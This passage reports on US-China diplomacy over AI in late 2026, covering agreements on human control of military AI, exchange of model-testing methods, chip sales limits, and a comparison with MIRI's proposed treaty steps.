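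Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

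Trump rejected international limits at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI." Xi has called for more international cooperation, but he has emphasized open-source AI and help for developing countries, which would spread the technology rather than restrict it. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control.

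The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their agreements so far resemble the early steps the MIRI team suggests for governments not ready for a full treaty, such as a joint declaration on prohibited uses of AI and a hotline between officials. The team's next steps would be harder for both governments, because each would have to tell the other every year where its data centers are and give notice before its largest training runs.
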